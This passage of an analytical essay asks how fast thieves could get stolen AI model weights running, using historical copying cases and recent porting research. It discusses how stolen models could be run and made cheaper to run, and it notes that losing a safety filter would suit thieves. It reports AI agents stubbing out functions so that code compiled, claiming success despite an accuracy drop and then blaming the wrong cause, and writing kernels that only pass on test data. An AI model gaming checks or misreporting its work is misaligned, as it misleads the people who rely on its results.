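Soviet industry limited how quickly and closely the engineers could copy the aircraft. Tupolev's staff could measure every part, but Soviet factories did not make many of the materials. For example, the Americans had used aluminium sheet a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, while Soviet mills produced sheet in metric sizes. For each part, the engineers had to choose between thicker sheet, which added weight, and thinner sheet, which was weaker. They saved time on the engines because they already had a suitable design, descended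 from an American engine that Soviet factories had built under licence in the 1930s.

Tupolev's engineers could compare each part with an original, which thieves with only the weights could not do. But the engineers had to make physical parts, which is much slower than editing code, so their 23 months are weak evidence of how long a port would take.

The ES computers are closer to running a stolen model, because their designers built machines to run existing software. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to develop a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Several Eastern European countries joined the project. Compatibility would let them use the large amount of software already written for IBM's machines.

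The first ES computers came out in the early 1970s, roughly four years after the decision. By then IBM had introduced System/370, the successor to System/360. Soviet-bloc engineers could copy and adapt IBM's operating systems, and IBM's published manuals described the instruction set, which defines what each machine command does. But the engineers could not reproduce IBM's factories, and Soviet-bloc factories had much more trouble producing reliable chips, memory and disk drives in large numbers.

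A stolen weight file resembles the IBM programs in this case, since the thieves have an exact copy and need something that will run it. Their task would be easier in one way, because they could use chips already on sale. But they would have no published manual for an unreleased model, and a wrong operation might still produce plausible text. On the ES machines, a wrong instruction would often have made a familiar program crash or give an answer the engineers knew to be wrong.

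IBM's faster release schedule also made the copy less valuable. The ES project gave Eastern Europe usable computers and a lot of software, but it committed the region to following another company's designs several years late. A thief who wanted to stay ahead with a stolen model would have the same problem over weeks or months.

### Two thefts of software

The theft of AMSC's wind-turbine software was much faster. AMSC, an American company, supplied electronics and control software to Sinovel, a large Chinese turbine maker. It gave Sinovel compiled software and kept the source code. In March 2011 Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, downloaded the code and left to work for Sinovel. By June, AMSC staff had found a modified version of the software running on a Sinovel turbine in China.

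This took about three months at most, because Sinovel may have had the software working before AMSC noticed. Sinovel already had turbines with AMSC's electronics in them, so it didn't need to build a new environment. It mainly needed the source code and someone who understood it, and Karabasevic provided both. US prosecutors said Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy more than $700 million of further products and services. AMSC lost over $1 billion in market value and cut nearly 700 jobs. A US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018.

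Thieves would be in a similar position to Sinovel if they had a developer's weights and code, one of its engineers, and the same kind of chips as the developer. The comparison is weaker if the developer runs the model on Google's TPUs and the thieves have only Nvidia or Huawei chips. A frontier lab's software also has many more parts than a turbine controller's, so one engineer is less likely to understand all of it.

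EternalBlue is the fastest of the four cases. It was an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break into a computer) that the US National Security Agency had developed for Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Within two weeks, security researchers had found tens of thousands of computers carrying a companion tool from the same release. On 12 May, 28 days after publication, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread ransomware, which locks people's files so that attackers can demand payment. The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

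The Shadow Brokers had published the exploit as working software, so the attackers didn't have to reconstruct it. They did have to add the ransomware and a way for the program to spread by itself. They also needed computers that lacked the fix Microsoft had released in March. Even so, the exploit's reliability depended on the version of Windows. In WannaCry, it worked well on Windows 7 but usually crashed computers running the older Windows XP.

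A published model that comes with working code could spread as fast as EternalBlue did. LLaMA and Miqu both spread within days. But EternalBlue is a poor parallel for weights without code, because the published files included everything needed to run it, and it was made for ordinary computers.

### What espionage did for East Germany

Individual cases can be misleading because people are more likely to write about spectacular successes and failures. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2017) studied an entire espionage programme instead. They used a surviving database from the East German secret police, the Stasi. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that Stasi informants abroad supplied between 1970 and 1989, each with a date, a code name for the source and keywords describing the content.

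Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each item to one or more industries. For each industry they then compared the inflow of information with later changes in total factor productivity, which is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in log(W / E) = b × information received + other factors

W is West German productivity in the industry and E is East German productivity. A negative b means the gap narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had obtained more information. The other factors included research spending or activity in both countries and how far behind the East German industry was at the start.

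They found that one standard deviation more stolen information, a typical difference between industries or years, narrowed the log productivity gap between East and West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives 7.3 points, from a later version of the study. The effect was largest in industries closest to the West German level. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the effect, so the quality of the stolen material mattered more than the amount.

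The Stasi might have sent more spies after industries that were going to improve anyway, which would make espionage look more effective than it was. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson used only information from informants who were already in place at the start. In another test, they used cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original estimate. They also found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had not received the information.

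The overall benefit is less certain. The 2017 version estimates that the average productivity gap between West and East Germany at the end of the Cold War, 189%, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. In electronics, the gap would have been 562% instead of 416%. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), estimates that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower. On that measure, the 2017 estimate is only about 2% or 3%, so the estimated total benefit grew several-fold between versions, even though the estimated effect of each unit of information hardly changed.

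The productivity figures are also uncertain, because planners rather than markets set most East German prices. The study covers changes across whole industries over several years, so it can't show how long engineers took to get any particular stolen item working.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, which they measured with patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had earlier judged the programme a failure, because the secrecy espionage required conflicted with the openness good research needs. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviet Union often had trouble using what it stole, and that many acquisitions led to technical dead ends.

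The finding about industries near the West German level fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory, since those industries presumably had more of the necessary knowledge. It also suggests that the Chinese laboratories closest to the American frontier would be best at running a stolen model. But they would gain the shortest lead from it, because their own next model might soon be as good. A laboratory further behind would gain more if it could get the model working, but that would probably take it longer.

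### Features of a fast copy

The table compares the cases by four features that could affect how fast a copier succeeds. The times run from when the copiers had the material, or decided to use it, to their first known working copy.

| Case | Exact digital copy | Suitable environment available | Quick test of success | People from the original project | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser, from articles alone | No | Mostly | Yes | No | No known success |
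| Soviet atomic bomb | No | No | No | No | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | No | No | No | Yes | 5 years |
| Tu-4 bomber | No | No | No | No | 23 months |
| ES computers | Software only | No | Yes | No | About 4 years |
| Sinovel's turbine software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 months at most |
| EternalBlue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 weeks at most |

Both fast cases had an exact digital copy, a suitable environment and a quick test, so the table can't separate the effects of the three. Seven cases are also too few for a forecast, and the projects differed enormously in size. The comparison still shows which obstacles a stolen model shares with the slow cases.

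Thieves with an exact digital copy don't have to recreate the most difficult part. For a model, that part is the result of training, and thieves would have all of it even if they could never have trained the model themselves. The weights contain a great deal of knowledge that the developer's staff could not write down, and thieves could still use it. The analogy with EternalBlue fails only for things the weight file leaves out, such as an unpublished formula or the tokenizer.

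Thieves with only the weights would be further than Sinovel was from having an environment to run what they stole. Like the ES engineers, they would have to build something to run software they already had. But most of a model's environment is itself software, and public inference engines supply much of it. The thieves would need to write any missing layer only once, whereas the ES engineers had to manufacture every machine. If the thieves also had the developer's code and the right chips, they would be much closer to Sinovel's position.

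Thieves can tell within minutes whether a model writes connected text, but they can't easily tell whether it is as good as the original. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the total energy of an explosion could agree with several different computer models of the explosion, some of them wrong in ways that would matter under other conditions. Similarly, a faulty port of an AI model can still get a respectable benchmark score.

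Testing is nevertheless far easier with a model than with a bomb. Bomb designers could run few tests and could not put instruments where they most wanted them without ruining the device. Thieves could run a model thousands of times a day and inspect every number it calculated. They could notice if those numbers suddenly became enormous or stopped changing, though small errors would be hard to spot.

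How much people can help depends on what they know. Karabasevic knew the code that Sinovel needed, but Britain still had large gaps in its knowledge despite having more than 20 Los Alamos veterans. The Soviet Union finished faster without any such veterans, but that comparison understates their value because Britain had fewer resources and its government was slow to release skilled staff. A thief with a developer's code would benefit most from an engineer who had worked on that model's software. A researcher who had trained the model might know little about why a particular line in a sampling program was there.

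Even the right engineer may not know which details matter. The laser builders wrongly believed their electrodes needed fine machining, and Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround that their service still needed. AI developers share more background knowledge than weapons laboratories did in the 1940s, since they read the same papers, use much of the same public software and hire each other's staff. A recruit may therefore save a capable laboratory little time on a conventional model, but far more on one with an unpublished layer.

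## Whether the barrier is shrinking

Thieves need documents or recruits only for the parts of the software stack that they can't download or write themselves. Public software covers more of the stack than it did when LLaMA leaked in 2023, and AI models can now write some of the rest. Both changes clearly help thieves who have the developer's code. They help much less with a layer that nobody outside the company has described, and closed developers publish less about their designs than they used to.

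### Shared engines and formats

Developers of open-weight models have settled on a few common tools, so outsiders rarely have to write a whole stack for a new model.

| Tool | What it standardises | What it leaves to the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors, a file format | A list of each tensor's name, size and number format, followed by the numbers | The tokenizer, the settings and the order of operations |
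| Hugging Face Transformers, a code library | Readable architecture code, and the layout of configuration and tokenizer files | Code for any new layer |
| vLLM and SGLang, engines for servers | Batching, cache management, splitting a model across chips, and the interface that other programs call | Code that connects the model to the engine, and kernels for any new operation |

vLLM gives out cache memory in small blocks as each text grows and adds new requests to a batch as others finish. *Adaptive and Resource-efficient Agentic AI Systems for Mobile and Embedded Devices* (2025), a survey, contrasts it with llama.cpp, which is slower on large servers but runs on many more kinds of machine. Almost every language model needs this scheduling and memory management, so thieves could reuse the code unchanged.

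Thieves would still have to write the code specific to the stolen model. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much code this took for Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with Gated DeltaNet layers, in two engines for phones. Engineers changed 42 files and more than 4,200 lines in Alibaba's MNN engine. In ExecuTorch they changed 20 files and more than 1,000 lines, but only to handle text on ordinary processors. A few thousand lines is a small program, but most of the effort goes into working out what the lines should do, and thieves without the architecture code would have less information to work from.

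Unlike some older formats, safetensors holds no program code, so a theft of the weights alone would reveal slightly less about the architecture.

### Support on release day

A developer that wants people to use its open-weight model often approaches the engine teams before release. It gives them the architecture code in confidence, or its own engineers write the code to be added to the engine. The teams add the new layers, compare their results with the developer's, and publish their version when the weights come out. DeepSeek and Qwen worked with vLLM in roughly this way.

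Huang and colleagues compared how soon four engines supported three small models that came out in 2026:

| Model | Released | llama.cpp | MNN | MLC-LLM | ExecuTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 March | Same day | Same day | 6 days | 30 days |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 April | Same day | 7 days | No support | No support |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 11 May | Same day | No support | No support | No support |

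llama.cpp's record looks like a great improvement on the 79 days it needed for Qwen3-Next, which introduced the same kind of layer as Qwen3.5. But the improvement is smaller than it looks. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, dates the first Qwen3.5 models to 15 February, so the engine teams had at least 15 days with the design before the 2B version came out. Huang and colleagues also count from the first public release or proposed change, which may come before the finished code.

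The MNN column shows how much a developer's cooperation matters. Alibaba makes both MNN and Qwen, and MNN supported Qwen3.5-2B immediately but took a week to support Google's model.

Thieves would get no such cooperation with an unreleased model, though each public release leaves behind tested code that they could reuse.

### How far designs have converged

Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds models from 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Developers have changed the position encoding, the activation function and the way attention heads share stored values, but the basic arrangement of layers has stayed the same. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts.

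They differ more in how they handle long texts:

| Model | Date | Method for long texts | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Attention with compressed stored values | DeepSeek-V3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Full attention in every other layer, nearby tokens only in the rest | Earlier public models |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Mostly Gated DeltaNet | Published research, new to llama.cpp |
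| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Sparse attention chosen by an indexer | New |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | The same sparse attention | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Mostly Gated DeltaNet | Qwen3-Next |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Compressed, sparse attention | New |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet and another form of sparse attention | Partly new |

Four of these eight models needed a feature that at least one major engine lacked. The list favours models that drew attention for their design, so the true share is probably lower. Most of the new methods spread quickly. For example, GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention less than five months after DeepSeek introduced it.

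A broader count suggests much more convergence. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected the operations used in 47 representative models, then tried to rebuild all 499 architectures in Hugging Face Transformers from those operations alone. They succeeded with 472 (94.6%) and found that only five needed a new operation. They checked that each rebuilt model gave the same outputs as the original on a few inputs, sometimes with random weights.

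The two counts differ because Oliaro and colleagues chose their operations in 2026, after Gated DeltaNet and DeepSeek's sparse attention had become public. Their result shows that a modest set of operations covers nearly all past designs, but not how often future designs will need a new one. They also had code for every model, which thieves with only the weights would lack.

New designs also arrive quickly. Five of the releases on Raschka's list for early 2026 came out within six days in February. Chen, Mi and colleagues argue in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) that models now change faster than engineers can port and tune the systems that serve them. If so, the public toolkit could keep growing and still lack something that a stolen model contains.

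### Ports that AI writes

The most impressive port by an AI model so far is of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He went from the first translated file to a version that passed every test in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

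Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Sumner supervised. For a while, the copies got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

Sumner had the original source code, which specified what every function should do, and more than a million automatic checks that did not depend on the programming language and showed when a function did something else. Thieves with only the weights would have neither. Even so, he later found 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one, the model had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that only large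 projects reached. A wrong constant in a model's architecture code could go unnoticed in the same way.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his employer's model. But Bun's code is public, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. The case is good evidence that thieves with a complete codebase could translate it much faster than they could have two years ago.

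Moving code between chips seems harder to automate than moving it between programming languages. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026), Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, moved ten small research projects from an Nvidia GPU to Google's TPUs. The projects trained or compressed small models, so they were simpler than a frontier model's stack in most respects. Eight of the ten ports preserved the original result. The typical port cost about $10 in model use and took under two hours of the agent's time, but a person had to step in 2.4 times on average.

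The agent failed in 53 of its 70 attempts, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In a separate test, the agent spread one project over four TPU chips and reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. A library was limiting the size of each chip's update before averaging the updates, when it should have averaged first. When asked about the drop, the agent blamed the TPU's lower precision. Sun and colleagues could rule that out because a single TPU chip with the same precision had matched the GPU.

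Agents have also had trouble adding new models to inference engines. Huang and colleagues had six existing agents try to add MiniCPM-V 4.6 to three phone engines, and only one of the 18 attempts worked. Some agents changed the part that describes the model but not the part that runs it, and one stopped before testing on the phone.

Huang and colleagues then built EngineAgent, which analyses an engine's structure and tries out its testing routines on models that already work. It completed nine of 12 ports, compared with four for the best existing agent. Much of its advantage therefore came from preparation that an organisation can do before it has the new model. Chen and colleagues describe a similar system that moved recent DeepSeek and GLM models to an older Nvidia chip and one of those models to a Chinese chip.

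The chip makers AMD, Huawei and Intel now publish instructions for AI agents on how to port models or tune kernels for their hardware, according to *AIPC* (2026).

### Kernels that AI writes

AI-written kernels have improved quickly too. In February 2025, the best reasoning models matched ordinary PyTorch code on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks in a test called KernelBench, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). Even then, DeepSeek-R1's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 36% to 72% when it could correct its work ten times.

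Oliaro and colleagues applied a harder test in 2026 by comparing five agents' kernels with expert-written kernels from production engines. Four of the agents beat the experts on between 89% and 95% of 132 operations when each operation ran alone. These agents typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each operation.

Those gains mostly disappeared inside complete models. Only 22 of 110 sets of kernels worked without changes. Some crashed on input sizes the agent had never tried, and others passed every check when tested separately but ruined the model's output. After Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, the best agent made the models 1.25 times as fast on average, and language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

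This result is more encouraging for thieves than it sounds, because they don't need to beat the experts' kernels, which they can download for any published operation. They need help with operations that have no good kernel, where the alternative is a slow general routine like those AMD's chip first used with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents in this test worked on operations that experts had already made fast, so the test doesn't show how well they would do from scratch.

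Anthropic's own test comes closer to that situation, although it concerns training rather than serving. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how slow the starting program is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. The results are still useful for comparing models, because they all started from the same program.

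Some AI-written kernels are fast only because they take shortcuts that work on the test data. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used hidden tests and found that leading models often wrote kernels that relied on particular values in the test data and so failed on other inputs.

Every one of these results depends on having something to compare the new code with:

| Work | Measured by | Standard of comparison | Available to thieves with only the weights? |
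|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Bun | Sumner | The original program's tests | No |
| Moving projects to TPUs | Sun and colleagues | The original code running on a GPU | No |
| Adding models to phone engines | Huang and colleagues, testing their own agent | Token scores from a working version | No |
| Writing kernels | Oliaro and colleagues | Experts' kernels, then complete models | Yes, once they have a slow version that works |
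| Speeding up training code | Anthropic, testing its own models | Fixed correctness checks | Yes, once they have a slow version that works |

AI therefore lowers the barriers more when thieves can check its output. Thieves with a slow but correct port can check every faster version against it, so AI can do much of the work of making the model cheap to run. Thieves who have the developer's code can check a translation against the original. But if thieves don't know whether their first port is correct, AI gives them more versions to try without showing them which one is right.

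### When the stolen model helps with its own port

A stolen model that can write software may help speed itself up. Thieves could first run it slowly on general-purpose routines and have it write faster kernels for its own layers. With each improvement, the same chips could run more copies, which could work on the remaining slow parts.

Even a very slow port could be fast enough for the model to start writing better kernels. Suppose an agent normally writes 50 tokens per second and needs 6 to 12 hours for a kernel. At 2.4 tokens per second, the speed of DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's chip on its first day, the same kernel would take about five to ten days. That overstates the delay, because some of the 6 to 12 hours is spent on tests, and separate copies could work on different kernels at once. For comparison, AMD's engineers took 26 days to tune the same model.

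The thieves could also write the kernels with an open-weight model, or pay for a closed one if they were willing to let its developer see their code. The stolen model helps them only to the extent that it does the job better than those models. That advantage could be large if it was well ahead in programming, but smaller if the kernels were routine.

The stolen model is also least reliable when thieves most need its help. Writing kernels for a large engine is a long task, and a model running on a slightly faulty port does worst on long tasks. The thieves could mistake a fault in the port for a limit of the model.

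Checking the code may then take longer than writing it. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. Thieves would have more trouble reviewing their code because, unlike Anthropic's reviewers, they would not know what it should do.

### Custom chips and systems of several models

The barrier could rise if closed developers rely more on chips such as Google's TPUs and on software that outsiders don't have. Sun and colleagues cite a field study of large models on a non-GPU chip, in which engineering work cost more than the hardware.

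Public software is reducing that work. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets programs written in ordinary PyTorch run on TPUs. *TorchTPU* (2026) describes an upcoming version of vLLM that uses the software to serve public models. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the agent moved a project to TorchTPU by adding 92 lines and changing none of the original files. Moving it to the older software took 135 new lines and a change to the original code.

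Most of these tools help people move code from GPUs to TPUs, but thieves would often want to move it from TPUs to GPUs. That is easier if the developer wrote ordinary PyTorch code for its TPUs, since the same code would need few changes to run on a GPU, and harder if the developer wrote its own TPU kernels. The developer's choice of programming tools may therefore matter as much as its choice of chip.

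Designing a model and its hardware together, for example by choosing the number of experts to suit a group of linked chips, mainly affects speed. The formulas would be the same on other hardware, so this would be a serious obstacle only for the largest users.

A product can also consist of several models, and thieves who copied one of them might miss the rest. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for example, a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should handle each request. How much thieves would lose depends on the missing part:

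- A small model that drafts tokens for a larger one to check only saves time.
- A router saves money, and thieves could send everything to the stronger model.
- A filter that blocks dangerous requests is something many thieves would be glad to lose.
- A separate model that searches a memory or judges many attempts could add real ability, and thieves would have to replace it.

Many systems made up of several AI agents run copies of a single model. The 64 workers on the Bun port all ran the same weights and differed only in their instructions. Thieves with one weight file and a suitable scaffold could build the same kind of system.

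### Whether public practice describes closed stacks

Nearly all the evidence for a shrinking barrier comes from open-weight models. It applies to a stolen closed model only if closed developers build their models in similar ways.

Some evidence suggests that closed models have designs similar to published ones. Google based Gemma on its Gemini research, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. xAI provided a more direct test in March 2024, when it published the weights of Grok-1, which customers had already used as a closed service. Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts transformer with no radically new kind of layer. Anthropic writes that all current frontier models use the Transformer architecture. That would rule out a completely unfamiliar design, but transformers can use many different attention methods, and one unpublished formula would be enough to make a stolen model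 hard to run.

Open-weight developers also have a reason to use conventional designs because they want outsiders to adopt their models. An unusual layer loses them users until the public engines support it, while closed developers need only their own engineers to support a layer. Google and OpenAI could also have left the parts that gave them an advantage out of Gemma and gpt-oss. Grok-1 dates from 2023 and came from a new company that was trying to catch up, so it may be a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

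Secrecy has also increased. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and eventually its weights, but when it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its architecture. When closed developers publish less, outsiders could take longer to notice if their designs stopped being conventional.

AI-written software could widen the difference, because it helps developers as well as thieves. An unusual layer used to take a developer months of kernel work for each new chip. If AI can do that work in days, developers can use more unusual layers and change them more often. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase overstates the productivity gain, but it suggests that the company's software is changing faster. If so, stolen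 documents and a former employee's memory would go out of date sooner.

Open-weight practice is therefore a good guide to what thieves can download, but less so to what a stolen weight file would contain. It is most reliable for general parts of the stack, such as batching and cache management, where closed and open developers face the same problems on similar chips, and least reliable for the few layers a company has tried hardest to keep secret.

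### What the measurements show

Measuring the trend well would require repeating the same kind of port every year and recording when the model ran, how faithfully it ran and what it cost. The available figures cover parts of this.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until users could run a new Qwen design on an unfinished version of llama.cpp | 38 days (2025) | About 3 days (2026) | Qwen's staff were more involved in the later port |
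| Share of operations where AI-written kernels did as well as the comparison code | Under 20% (2025) | 89% to 95% for four agents (2026) | Different tasks, and the later agents had hours for each |
| Share of public architectures that existing operations can rebuild | No figure | 94.6% (2026) | Nobody has repeated the count by year of release |
| Time to port a model with an unpublished layer from its weights | No figure | No figure | No public test |

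The first two rows suggest rapid improvement, even allowing for their weaknesses, but both concern people who knew what the software was supposed to compute. Progress on fidelity is less clear, since a few companies still serve gpt-oss-120b with fidelity well below the reference even though the model is fully documented.

A closed developer could fill in the last row by giving an outside team the weights of a retired model, without the code, and recording how long the team took to reach each of the four thresholds. Because the developer would still have the original, it could measure how closely the team's version matched it, which thieves would have to guess. Repeating the exercise each year with the latest AI tools and a model of similar novelty would show whether keeping the software secret was becoming less useful. The developer would have good reason to share the details only with its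 government, because a full account of the methods would also help thieves.
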